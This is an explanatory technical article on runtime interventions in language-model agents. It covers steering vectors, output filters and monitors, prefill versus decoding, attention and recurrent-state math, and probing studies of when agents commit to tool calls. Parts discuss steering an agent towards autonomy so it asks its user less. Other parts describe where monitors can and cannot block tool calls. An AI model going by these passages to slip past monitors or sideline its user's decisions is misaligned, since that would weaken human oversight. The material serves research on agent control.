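# Runtime interventions during token generation in language-model agents

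## How an agent produces a tool call and where an intervention can act

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The model produces only text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Software around the model finds the tool calls in that text, runs them and returns the results to the model. This repeats until the model writes an ordinary reply to the user.

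Developers can change how an agent behaves by training the model further or by rewriting its instructions. They can also intervene while the agent runs, without changing the model's weights. Some of these interventions start when the model begins processing its prompt. Others start only when it begins generating its response, and by then processing the prompt may have largely determined whether the agent asks the user, searches the web or runs code.

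### One turn of an agent

Suppose a user uploads a price list in dollars and writes, "Convert these prices to euros." The agent has three tools: ask_user asks the user a question, web_search queries a search engine, and code_execute runs a script. The request doesn't specify which day's exchange rate to use, so the agent could reasonably start by asking for the date, looking up today's rate, or running a script with a rate remembered from training. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, gave an agent these three tools, plus two for reading and writing files, and ran it through 50 scenarios with prepared tool responses.

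The prompt is far longer than the user's message. Most of it is the scaffold, the fixed part with role instructions, tool descriptions and format templates. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. The prompt contains a system message, the list of tools with their parameters, general instructions, a message on file permissions and network access, and a description of the working environment. The user's message comes after all of these. The permissions message also covers when to ask the user before running a shell command, so some of the agent's apparent caution comes from text that its developers wrote.

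Prefill is the pass in which the model processes all of these tokens before generating any. At the last token of the prompt, called the final prompt position, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the server draws the first token of the response from those probabilities. During decoding, the server feeds each new token back into the model and draws the next one from the resulting probabilities, until the response is complete.

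The first generated token depends on a computation at the final prompt position, which is part of prefill. An intervention on the model's activations that starts with decoding can therefore influence the second token at the earliest. In some formats the first token already opens a tool call, so such an intervention comes too late to affect whether the model calls a tool or answers in text. Many agents, however, write some reasoning before the call, and the tool's name may come hundreds of tokens later, leaving many more tokens in which to intervene.

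After the model generates text, software has to find the tool call in it. vLLM, an open-source server for language models, puts the tool definitions into the prompt and runs a parser over the output. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the model generates without constraints under the "auto" setting, so the arguments may be malformed. In the example, the parser might find a call to web_search with the query "dollar euro exchange rate today".

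So far nothing has happened outside the model. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, the model "emits a structured request", and other software carries it out. The application runs the search, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. A turn in this sense is one round of prefill, decoding and tool call. (Bolin uses the word more broadly, for the whole stretch from the user's message to the agent's reply, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.)

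### Prefill on later turns

Prefill happens again on every turn. On the second turn of the example, the prompt contains the first prompt, the call to web_search, and the search results. The model has to process at least the new part before it can generate anything.

*AgentServe* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running several agents on one graphics card and distinguishes two kinds of prefill. A "cold prefill" processes the long system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request at the start of a session. A "resume prefill" adds a tool result or similar fragment to a context that the server has already processed and stored. The stretches of decoding in between are short, and many produce only a function call. Prefill takes most of the computation in such workloads, whereas decoding takes most of it in a chatbot that reads a question and writes a long answer.

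Resuming works only while the stored part matches the new prompt exactly from its beginning. According to Bolin, the match breaks in Codex when the tools, model, working directory or permissions change mid-conversation. The Codex team tries to append a message about such a change instead of editing an earlier one. When a conversation grows too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. After a failed match or a compaction, the server has to process old material again.

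Text that the model generates during decoding on turn one becomes part of the prompt on turn two. If the server keeps the internal results from turn one, any changes an intervention made to them carry over. If it recomputes them from the text without the intervention, only the text carries over. Two laboratories could therefore apply the same "decode-only" intervention to the same agent but run different experiments because their servers handle history differently.

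### Residual stream, KV cache and recurrent state

The model keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the model turns the vector after the last layer into probabilities for the next token. In Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, the model Yap studied, the vector has 2,048 numbers and passes through 40 layers.

Each position also needs information from earlier positions, which current models supply in two ways. One is attention, in which a layer stores a key and a value for every token. The key is roughly a label, and the value is the content filed under it. At each new token, the layer compares that token's query with all the stored keys and mixes the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. The stored keys and values make up the KV cache, which grows with every token.

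A recurrent layer has a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that it updates at each token. When the agent in the example writes its call to web_search, an attention layer can still look up the word "euros" in the user's request, but a recurrent layer can use only what remains of that word in its state after the updates for all later tokens.

Hybrid models mix the two. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, keeps a catalogue of model designs, most of them with openly released weights, that runs to late November 2026. Five of them show the range:

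| Model | Attention layers | Recurrent layers | KV cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 64 | 0 | 256 KiB |
| GLM-5.2 | 78 | 0 | 93 KiB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16 | 48 | 64 KiB |
| Kimi K3 | 24 | 69 | 27 KiB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12 | 48 | 12 KiB |

The saving explains why developers build hybrids. At a context of 131,072 tokens, Granite's cache takes 32 GiB and that of Qwen3.8-27B, a model of similar size, takes 8 GiB. (The number of attention layers is not the only factor: GLM-5.2 compresses its keys and values heavily.)

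Hybrids, which combine attention with recurrent layers, are a sizeable minority. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts the mechanisms in 101 catalogue entries. Fifteen combine attention with DeltaNet, Lightning or Kimi Delta layers, which are recurrent or close to it, and another seven contain recurrent Mamba or mLSTM layers. Nearly four fifths of the entries use attention without any of these layers, and only one, xLSTM 7B, has no attention. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B is a hybrid with three recurrent layers for each attention layer, so a finding about it need not hold for the majority.

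In at least one recent model, the two phases do not run through the same layers. DeepSeek (2026) released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September with 8 billion active parameters for input tokens and 16 billion for output tokens. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* explains this difference by noting that the 40 layers form an encoder of 20 and a decoder of 20, and that prefill runs only the encoder. A researcher who added a vector at layer 30 of such a model would have almost no prompt tokens to add it to.

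### Steering, filters and monitors

Runtime interventions fall into three families according to what they act on. Steering changes activations, the numbers the model computes internally. Output filters change tokens, and monitors read what the agent is doing and can trigger a response.

**Steering.** The basic form adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer:

x' = x + αv

Here x is the residual stream at some token position, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength and x' is what the next layer receives. The usual way to obtain v is a difference of means, which Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, describe as the difference between average activations on positive and negative examples, at a fixed layer and token position:

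v = (mean of x over examples with the behaviour) − (mean of x over examples without it)

For the price-list agent, a researcher could collect prompts that lead the model to ask the user and matching prompts that lead it to act alone. She would record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, average the recordings within each group, and subtract the "act alone" average from the "ask" average. Adding the resulting vector should make the model more likely to ask, and a negative α should make it more likely to act alone. Yap instead trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, on the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero. He then converted the probe's weights back into a direction in the residual stream, but did not compare the outcome with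 a plain difference of means.

Values of α mean little without the length of v, because the size of the shift depends on both. Yap's vector for autonomy has length 10.58 and his vector for deference has length 28.54, so at α = 2 the first moves the residual stream by about 21 units and the second by about 57.

The formula does not specify which token positions receive the vector. Prefill-only steering adds it only at prompt tokens, decode-only steering only at generated tokens, and all-positions steering at both. All three require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack.

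An **output filter** is a rule or classifier that forbids, replaces or stops generated tokens without changing the computation that produces them. Servers already use filters for formatting. Under vLLM's "required" setting, the server constrains decoding so that the response contains at least one tool call that fits its schema. The price-list agent then cannot answer in text, but it still chooses among its three tools. A developer can also name the function that the model must call. If the developer names web_search, the model no longer chooses the tool but still writes the query. In that case, vLLM guarantees that software can parse the call, but expressly does not guarantee that the call is a good one. A newer edition of vLLM's *Tool Calling* adds a switch, on by default, for format constraints on tools marked as strict.

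**Monitors.** A monitor may read the agent's text, its activations or its proposed actions. How it can intervene depends on where it runs. The natural place is between a tool call and its execution, before the request has had any effect. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)*, the guide to a component that runs tools automatically, directs developers who want human approval or conditional execution to write the agent loop themselves, so that they control what happens between the call and its execution.

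A monitor inside the application cannot always act between a tool call and its execution. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually receives the request and its result together. The monitor could then report a bad search but not prevent it. When a monitor does block a call, it often has to send the model a message, for instance that the user must approve the script first. The message is added to the conversation, and the model processes it in the next prefill. So even a monitor that watches only generated output can end up influencing the model through the prompt.

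### Next action, later behaviour and disposition

A report that an intervention "changed the agent's behaviour" can mean several things.

An agent given the price-list prompt many times might call ask_user in 70% of runs, web_search in 20% and code_execute in 10%. These proportions reflect its disposition, which is its tendency towards each available action, given the prompt, before it generates anything. A filter that forbids ask_user changes the next action in the runs where the agent would have called it, but doesn't change the agent's disposition on that prompt. If the filter is removed and the agent starts again from the same prompt, it calls ask_user as often as before.

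Later behaviour may still change. Because the agent searched instead of asking, it now has today's exchange rate in its context, and it may run the conversion without ever asking about the date. It may equally ask the user one step later whether today's rate will do. Only a test that follows the agent over further turns, with the intervention switched off, can show which happens.

On the first turn, an intervention confined to decoding cannot alter the disposition, because prefill ends before decoding begins. On later turns it might, since each new prompt contains what the agent has written so far. It is less clear how an effect would carry over from one turn to the next. Zhu and Zhu steered models for only a few tokens, starting at the final prompt position, and found effects that often outlasted the steering. They offer two explanations, which they say their experiments cannot distinguish.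 The steering may have created a lasting internal state that governs what follows, or the first altered words may have influenced the rest by becoming part of the context. If the second explanation is right, pasting those words into an unsteered model's context should have the same effect, and an ordinary filter could achieve it too.

Tool-call totals for a whole run don't show how an intervention changed the agent's behavior. Yap let each agent run for up to five turns and added up its tool calls, so a lower number of questions could come from a different first move, from what that move led to, or from a changed tendency to ask on every turn.

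### What counts as deference

Deference means leaving a decision to the user. An agent can defer by asking what the user wants, seeking permission before a risky step, or doing only what the user authorized even when doing more looks useful. In the example, the agent defers if it asks for the date of the exchange rate, or if it converts the prices without also "correcting" a figure that looks wrong.

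Researchers often measure deference by counting the agent's questions to the user. When the agent has an ask_user tool, the log records each question as a tool call, so nobody has to judge from the text whether the agent was deferential. Yap scored a run as deferential if it contained any call to ask_user and as autonomous if it contained none. Because the two scores are exact opposites, a fall in one doesn't independently confirm a rise in the other.

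The count also misses much deferential behavior. Yap built his deference vector from prompts about taking instructions literally, not challenging the user and holding back suggestions, none of which requires a question. An agent can also ask questions in plain text. Bolin notes that the message that hands control back to the user may be a follow-up question, which a count of tool calls would not include. The count would also rate an agent as deferential if it asked about trivial matters but deleted a file without permission.

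An agent may also ask no questions because it has stopped working. When Yap raised the strength of the autonomy vector to 5, the model made no tool calls in any scenario, which would count as perfect autonomy by the score alone. He therefore also counted calls to the other tools. In his results, a drop in questions is evidence of greater autonomy only where those calls increased.

In March 2026, Yap reported that a steering vector made the one hybrid model he tested ask far less and act far more when it was added at all positions, but had no detectable effect when it was added only during decoding. This result made it a pressing question how far steering, filters and monitors that act only during decoding can change which tools an agent uses and how much it leaves to its user.

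## What the architecture lets a change at a generated token affect

Yap's explanation for his result is that the model's recurrent layers store the decision to ask or act during prefill, and that this stored decision then determines what the model generates. If that were a general property of recurrent or attention layers, interventions made only during decoding could do little. The equations for both kinds of layer are short enough to check this by hand.

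### Three routes

Suppose the price-list agent has started to write its reasoning, and a researcher adds a steering vector at every new token. The vector enters the current token's residual stream at one layer, and the remaining layers carry its effect to the probabilities for the next token. The effect through this direct route does not weaken with a longer prompt, and it ends when the steering ends.

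Steering at one token can affect later tokens through the model's memory. Layers above the point of steering compute their keys, values and recurrent updates from the altered residual stream, and the model uses these when it processes later tokens. Layers below that point store what they would have stored without steering. Yap added his autonomy vector at layer 22 of 40, counting from 0. If he added it at that layer's output, it could alter the memory of 5 of the model's 10 attention layers and 12 of its 30 recurrent layers.

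Steering acts through the text when the altered probabilities lead the server to sample a different token. Every layer then processes that token, including the layers below the steered one, and the token stays in the conversation after steering stops.

A small change in the probabilities may not change the text. Suppose that, just before the model writes the tool's name, its logit (the score it converts into a probability) is 6 higher for ask_user than for web_search. The odds in favour of ask_user are about 400 to 1. A steering vector that narrows this gap by 2 reduces the odds to about 55 to 1, so the agent still almost always asks the user. If the gap had been only 1, the same vector would have made web_search more likely. Decode-only steering can therefore fail because the prompt has produced a strong preference, even though the vector directly affects the choice of tool.

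An experimenter can separate the effects of memory from those of text by forcing the steered model to write the tokens that the unsteered model would have written, and then switching the steering off. Any remaining change in behaviour must come from memory, because the text is the same.

### Attention as a weighted average

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. For the current token, the output o of one head is a weighted average of the stored values:

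o = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the current token's query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the number of entries in a key. The weight aⱼ is larger when q matches kⱼ more closely.

Suppose an attention head puts 90% of its weight on the prompt tokens and 10% on the generated tokens. If steering adds the same change Δ to the value vector of every generated token without changing the attention weights, the head's output changes by 0.1Δ. Adding Δ to the value vectors of the prompt tokens instead would change it by 0.9Δ.

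This is a weaker reason to expect little from decode-only steering than it seems, because steering usually changes the attention weights too. It also changes the keys of the generated tokens, and the exponential turns a moderate change in the match between query and key into a large change in weight. Adding 2.2 to the exponent multiplies a token's weight by 9 before normalization. If this happens to every generated token in the example, their combined share rises from 10% to 50%. Subtracting 2.2 instead cuts their share to about 1%.

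The query changes too, because the layer computes it from the current token's steered residual stream. A head that was attending to the word "euros" in the user's request may now attend to the message about when to seek permission. Most of the attention weight is still on the prompt, but the head takes different information from it.

A long prompt does not necessarily receive a large share of a head's attention, because heads weight tokens unevenly. If a head weighted every token equally, 1,000 generated tokens after a 9,000-token prompt would receive 10% of the weight. The 0.1Δ in the example therefore applies only to the memory route, for one head with one division of weight. The vector in the current token's own residual stream does not pass through the head's weighted average.

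*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) proposes editing the stored keys and values (the KV cache) once, instead of adding a vector repeatedly during decoding. The edit is meant to push small models towards the reasoning style of larger ones.

### When a steered token can stand in for a prompt token

Developers often change an agent's behaviour by adding a sentence to its prompt. Zhu and Zhu worked out when steering an existing token has the same effect on an attention head as adding a new one.

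Their first theorem concerns the last token of the prompt. Let W_Q, W_K and W_V be the matrices with which a head computes queries, keys and values from the residual stream, and let h be the residual stream of the token that does the reading. The theorem requires a direction z such that

W_V z = 0 and (W_Q h) · (W_K z) ≠ 0.

If moving a token along z changes how well its key matches the query but leaves its value unchanged, then there is a vector r that, when added to the last prompt token, gives the head exactly the output it would have had with one more token in the prompt. This condition is easy to meet because a head's value usually has far fewer entries than the residual stream, so many directions leave it unchanged.

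For example, suppose the last prompt token has weight 1 and value v, and the token that a developer might add has weight 3 and value u. Together they would contribute v + 3u to the fraction's numerator and 4 to its denominator. To contribute the same on its own, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value of (v + 3u)/4. Moving its residual stream three quarters of the way towards that of the added token gives it the right value. Adding a suitable multiple of z then brings its weight to 4 without changing the value.

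The vector r fits one query, but later tokens have different queries. Zhu and Zhu prove that the match stays exact for any new query that preserves two ratios: the weight of the added token relative to the original one, and the factor by which steering multiplies the original token's weight. If keys have 128 entries, the query can vary in at least 126 dimensions while the match stays exact. For other queries, the error is at most proportional to their distance from the set that preserves both ratios.

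A second theorem extends the result to several steered tokens and several added ones, with the same vector at every steered position. Each extra token can add a constraint on the later queries, so steering more positions may make the match more fragile. Zhu and Zhu tested this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight transformer. As they added prompt tokens or steered tokens, the region of exact matching shrank and the errors tended to grow. They used the model's real attention computation, including the normalization and position encoding that the proofs leave out.

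The second theorem is the relevant one for decode-only steering, although its set of steered tokens always includes at least the last prompt token. The algebra uses only the steered tokens' keys and values, regardless of where they came from, so the same argument should hold for generated tokens alone. A steered generated token could then have the same effect on every later token as an instruction in the prompt, but the steering might have to be very strong. If the instruction would have had 99 times the generated token's weight, steering would have to multiply that token's weight by 100.

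These results rest on what Zhu and Zhu call fixed-state assumptions. They compare outputs at a single layer and hold the query and the rest of the context constant. In a running model, steering at one layer changes the queries and stored vectors in the layers above, and a different token changes everything after it. A layer also has many heads, which all receive the same r, and there may be no vector that satisfies every head. The theorems therefore establish that attention lets a steered token replace a prompt token in one head, but not that an ordinary steering vector does so across a whole model.

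Some evidence suggests that ordinary vectors partly reproduce the effect of a written instruction. Zhu and Zhu computed the vector that came closest to reproducing the effect of a written safety instruction across all heads of a layer. In OLMo 3 7B, this vector had a positive cosine similarity with the difference-of-means vector at every layer they evaluated, so the two pointed partly in the same direction.

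### Trading positions against strength

The weighted average also allows a comparison between weak steering at many positions and strong steering at one. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector with strength λ at a set of positions and wants the same effect on a head from a single position j in that set. Zhu and Zhu give the strength to use there:

β* = λ Σaᵢ / aⱼ

The sum runs over all the positions in the original set. Steering 128 equally weighted positions at a strength of 0.1 corresponds to steering one of them at 12.8. When the weights differ, counting positions gives the wrong strength. For example, if two positions hold a quarter and three quarters of the weight, an experimenter who wants to replace steering both at λ would have to steer the first alone at 4λ or the second alone at 1.33λ.

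The rule follows from the value part of the average. Each steered position contributes its share of the attention weight times the steering strength times the change in value, so two interventions have the same effect when share times strength is equal. The match is exact if steering doesn't change the weights. Otherwise, Zhu and Zhu's upper bound on the error includes the square of the strength, so the guarantee weakens quickly when one position must be steered more strongly to replace many. In their test on OLMo 3 7B, with 128 positions at strength 0.1, the predicted strength still gave the smallest average error of those tried. They add that the setting that best matches the attention output need not be the best one for behaviour.

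The same reasoning applies to two groups of positions, which complicates the comparison between prefill-only and decode-only steering. In a head where the prompt holds 90% of the weight and the generated tokens 10%, a strength of 2 on the prompt corresponds to a strength of 18 on the generated tokens. Yap compared the two modes at equal strengths, and tried decode-only steering at 1 and 2. He did not measure how his model divided its attention. If the division was similar to the one in this example, decode-only steering was a much weaker intervention on memory than prefill-only steering at the same strength. Raising the strength might not have helped, since his model stopped calling tools when he steered all positions at 5.

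### Gating and overwriting in a recurrent layer

The recurrent layers in Yap's model are Gated DeltaNet layers, a design that Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced. The recurrent state of each head is a matrix S that works like a lookup table. Multiplying it by a query q returns a value, o = Sq. At each token, the layer replaces S with a new state S′:

S′ = g S (I − b k kᵀ) + b v kᵀ

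The new token supplies a key k, which the layer scales to length 1, and a value v. The symbol I stands for the identity matrix. The gate g and the writing strength b are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer also computes from the token. (Yang and colleagues call them α and β, letters that already stand for steering strengths here.)

The gate shrinks everything in the state by the same factor. The term with b k kᵀ removes a fraction b of what the state held under the new key, and the last term writes a fraction b of the new value in its place. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out a trade-off between these operations, since the overwrite affects one key at a time and the gate can forget only across the whole state.

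A small difference in the gate can determine whether the prompt's contribution to the state lasts through a long stretch of reasoning. Suppose the prompt adds something to the state that favours asking the user, and no later token overwrites it. With a constant gate of 0.99, 37% of it remains after 100 generated tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. With a gate of 0.999, 90% remains after 100 tokens and 37% after 1,000.

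*Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) measures how many tokens the memory spans as 1/(1 − average gate), which gives 100 tokens for an average gate of 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. The paper assumes a short span to make its analysis of training tractable, so it offers no evidence that trained models forget quickly. Real gates also vary across tokens and heads. According to *FG²-GDN* (2026), all dimensions of a Gated DeltaNet head forget at the same rate, while each dimension has its own rate in Kimi Delta Attention, a related layer. A head in that layer may therefore retain some information from the prompt while other information fades.

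Overwriting can act much faster than the gate. Let the state hold a value v under a key k, and let a generated token write the opposite value, −v, under the same key with strength 0.5. With a gate of 0.99, the calculation is

0.99 × (1 − 0.5) v − 0.5 v = −0.005 v.

One token has almost completely cancelled the stored value. If the generated token's key is instead at right angles to k, the overwrite misses the stored value and 99% of it remains. A key that partly overlaps k leaves an amount in between, such as about 62% at an angle of 60 degrees.

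How well the state retains what the prompt wrote to it depends on which keys the generated tokens use. *SpectralShift* (2026) splits the rate of forgetting between two positions into a part due to the gates, which is the same for the whole head, and a part due to overwriting, which differs between directions in the state.

Yang and colleagues tested how well such memories last. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on texts of about 4,000 tokens, hid a piece of information in a longer or shorter text, and asked for it back. With a pass key in repetitive filler of about 8,000 tokens, their results were as follows:

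| Model | Gate | Overwriting | Pass key recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | no | yes | 98.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | yes | 91.8% |
| Mamba2 | yes | no | 30.4% |

A recurrent state can evidently carry something from the prompt across thousands of tokens, but less reliably when the intervening text contains more information to store. When Yang and colleagues hid a number in real essays, Gated DeltaNet recalled it in 92.2% of cases at 4,000 tokens but only 29.6% at 8,000, which was longer than any sequence in its training. Recalling a number also differs from keeping a tendency to ask, and an agent's tool descriptions and search results are very different from repetitive filler.

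Steering during decoding can affect every term in the update because the layer computes them all from the residual stream. A vector added below the layer may change the value a token writes (v), the key it writes under (k), how strongly it writes (b), and how much of the old state it keeps (g). A vector that lowered g would clear the prompt's contribution within a few tokens, while one that altered only values under unrelated keys would leave that contribution unchanged.

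A direct edit to the state can also shape a whole response. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) added a vector once to the recurrent state of RWKV-v5 7b, a language model without attention, at the last token before its answer. Asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote it in French when the vector represented French over English. Much of this effect may have come through the generated text, since a story that opens in French tends to continue in French. They also found that steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of the two separately. They suggest this is because residual-stream steering already changes the state, as one would expect from the update equation.

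Attention and recurrence both let generated tokens change the information available at later steps, but the prompt can still outweigh them in either case. The architecture alone therefore does not determine whether a change during decoding has an effect. That depends on attention weights, gates and keys, which have to be measured on the particular model.

Yap's account is possible under these equations, but his experiment does not establish that the decision is stored in the recurrent state, because his model also has ten attention layers that can retrieve information from prompt tokens at any point during decoding. A decision could persist through repeated attention to the same prompt, even if the recurrent state retained no trace of that decision. Attention layers do contribute in such hybrids. On tests of finding facts in real documents of up to about 2,000 tokens, Yang and colleagues'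 purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, and a hybrid that added attention over a window of that length averaged 39.0%.

His steering vector may also be wrong for generated tokens, because he derived it from activations at the last token of contrasting prompts. The same direction may represent something else, or very little, at a token in the middle of a sentence or a tool call. Decode-only steering would then fail regardless of what the architecture allowed.

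### The first generated token

Because the first generated token comes out of prefill, the interventions differ in the earliest token they can change:

| Intervention | Where it first acts | Earliest generated token it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill-only or all-positions steering | Prompt tokens | First |
| Zhu and Zhu's prefix steering | Final prompt position | First |
| Output filter | Probabilities for the first token | First |
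| Decode-only steering | Computation on the first generated token | Second |

An output filter can change the first token because it acts on the probabilities that prefill produces. A filter and a decode-only vector may both be labeled "during generation", but only the filter can stop an agent from opening a tool call with its first token.

Even then, decode-only steering may influence which tool the agent names. Yap describes his scenarios as ReAct-style, after a format in which the agent writes a thought before each action. If his agents wrote these thoughts, decode-only steering applied the vector during nearly all of the reasoning and just before the tool's name, so the one-token delay alone cannot explain why it had no detectable effect.

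The boundary between prefill and generation also affects how to read Zhu and Zhu's behavioural results. They describe prefix steering as a brief intervention at the start of generation, but its one-token version changes only the final prompt position, so it counts as prefill-only steering. The five-token version covers that position and four generated tokens. Its success does not rule out that steering would fail completely if it began one token later.

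### Repeated prefill across turns

The labels "prefill-only" and "decode-only" can change meaning over several turns. For example, an agent might start with a 3,000-token prompt, then write 200 tokens and receive a 300-token tool result on each turn. When it starts writing on turn five, its context holds 5,000 tokens, 800 of which it wrote itself.

If the server has kept its stored results throughout, decode-only steering has left its mark on the memory of those 800 tokens, and prefill-only steering has affected the other 4,200. If the server processes the whole history again on each turn, the numbers change:

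| Steered positions in memory at the start of turn five | Server keeps stored results | Server processes the history again |
|---|---|---|
| Decode-only steering | 800 | 0 |
| Prefill-only steering | 4,200 | 5,000 |

After reprocessing, the only remaining effect of the earlier decode-only steering is the words it changed. Prefill-only steering now also covers the agent's past reasoning and tool calls, so it is applied to everything except the response in progress.

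Recurrent layers make reprocessing harder to avoid. When a new prompt differs from the stored history only near the end, a server can drop the last few entries from a KV cache and continue from there. A recurrent state blends each token with everything before it, so the server cannot remove the last few tokens. Unless it saved a copy of the state at the point where the new prompt diverges, it has to reprocess from an earlier copy or from the beginning.

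Yap does not report whether his software reprocessed the history between turns. If it did, his decode-only condition began each turn with a memory computed without steering, while his prefill-only condition also steered the agent's own earlier output. Part of the gap between the two conditions could then come from this reprocessing. The first turn avoids this problem because the agent has not yet written anything, so comparing only the first actions would show how much of the gap remains.

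## Studies that read the decision from activations and date the commitment

Yap's account holds only if the model has settled its choice by the end of prefill. Researchers can test this in other models without steering them. Some record activations at the final prompt position, let the model finish, and train a probe to predict from the activations what it did. Others stop a model partway through its reasoning, sample many continuations from that point, and count how they end. Probing studies tend to date the commitment early and resampling studies late, partly because they select different cases.

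### Tool calls predicted before any reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they act. They took prompts from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. When2Call gives the model a request and a list of tools, which may be empty, and tests whether it chooses correctly between calling a tool, answering directly, asking for missing information and saying that it cannot help. Calling a tool is the correct choice in about 57% of the examples. BFCL is a function-calling benchmark, and the team combined two kinds of prompt from it, simple requests that a listed tool can fulfil and requests that no listed tool fits.

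They noted whether the model called a tool in each run and extracted the residual stream at nine positions. The first was the final prompt position. The others ran from the start of the reasoning, through points such as 5%, 10% and 75% of its length, to its last token and the first token after it. For each position and a sample of layers, they trained a separate probe:

P(tool call) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))

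Here x is the residual stream and w is the probe's learned weights. The team evaluated the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen run with a tool call higher than a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

At the final prompt position, AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three. It dropped at about the 5% point of the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The first and last readings agreed in over 80% of cases. Two unrelated readings would agree in 51% of cases if each came out as "tool call" 57% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B, reported in an appendix, had a similar curve, but its early readings agreed less often with the last one.

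This result is informative because, in the runs that Esakkiraja and colleagues studied, hundreds of tokens of reasoning often came between the probe's reading and the action. By contrast, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) analyses a case in which the first generated token settles whether the model calls a tool. In that case, a probe at the final prompt position reads the same computation that produces the call.

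Their probes reveal little about deference, because the "no tool" label covers both runs in which the model asks for missing information and runs in which it answers directly. A probe could predict that label perfectly and still not predict whether an agent will ask its user a question in plain text.

A probe at the final prompt position also cannot distinguish two runs from the same prompt, because the activations there are identical apart from numerical noise. The runs diverge only when the server samples different tokens. At best, the probe can read how likely the agent is to take each action. Suppose half the prompts lead to a tool call in 90% of runs and the other half in 10%. A probe that separated the two groups perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.90, even though one run in ten on every prompt goes against the more likely action. The high scores show that most of these prompts strongly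 favour one action, but not that prefill fixes the action in each run.

### What a probe may be reading instead

A probe could score well on the BFCL prompts by detecting whether a listed tool fits the request, and on When2Call by detecting an empty tool list. Both facts help determine what the model does, but the model could represent them without having decided what to do.

A probe may also detect how hard the request is. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked which tasks each of six models failed without tools. They then trained probes on activations at the last prompt token to predict those failures, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. The models' tool use often did not match these predictions. With tools available and no instruction on how sparingly to use them, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks.

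Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it called one. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. Across four models, tool need and tool use did not match in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last prompt token. Steering along a direction that represents the need for a tool may therefore have little effect on whether the model calls one, even if that direction predicts need well.

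Esakkiraja and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training their probe on the calls the models actually made. But where the need for a call and the call itself coincide, the probe can still use either. They also changed some of the actions by steering along a direction computed from the same activations, but they did this during both prefill and decoding.

Later in the reasoning, a probe may be picking up the next word rather than the model's decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed the token just before its reasoning first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate about to appear in 96.6% of cases. Another, trained on the same activations to identify the model's final answer, was right in 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice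 exam questions, however, a different type of probe read the final answer more strongly than the next option mentioned, even before the reasoning had mentioned any option.

This objection is weak at the final prompt position of a reasoning model, where the model is about to write the opening of its reasoning and not a tool call. It is stronger at the last reasoning token, where the model is about to write either a call or an answer. The near-perfect readings at that token would appear whether the model had decided long before or only just then.

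### Whether the dip is indecision

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. Some evidence shows that wavering in the text can accompany a change inside the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 671B and GPT-OSS 120B, for the answers they were heading towards. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's reading shifted a lot.

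The dip is nevertheless poor evidence that the outcome became open again. The probes at every position predict the final action, and the first reading already predicted it well. If the early reasoning had reopened the choice in many runs, the first reading would have predicted poorly too. The model may have leaned less strongly towards one action at the 5% mark, but it must usually have ended with the one that the prompt favoured.

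The probe's position offers a simpler explanation. The final prompt position normally holds the same template token in every run, whereas the 5% mark falls on a different word each time. Esakkiraja and colleagues report average lengths of 158 to 1,062 tokens across groups of unsteered runs, so the mark comes roughly 8 to 53 tokens in. In their printed examples, the model restates the request in its first sentence or two. The residual stream at such a token may mostly serve to continue the restatement, while the information about the tool call remains available in the prompt's stored keys and values, where a probe that reads one token at one layer would miss it.

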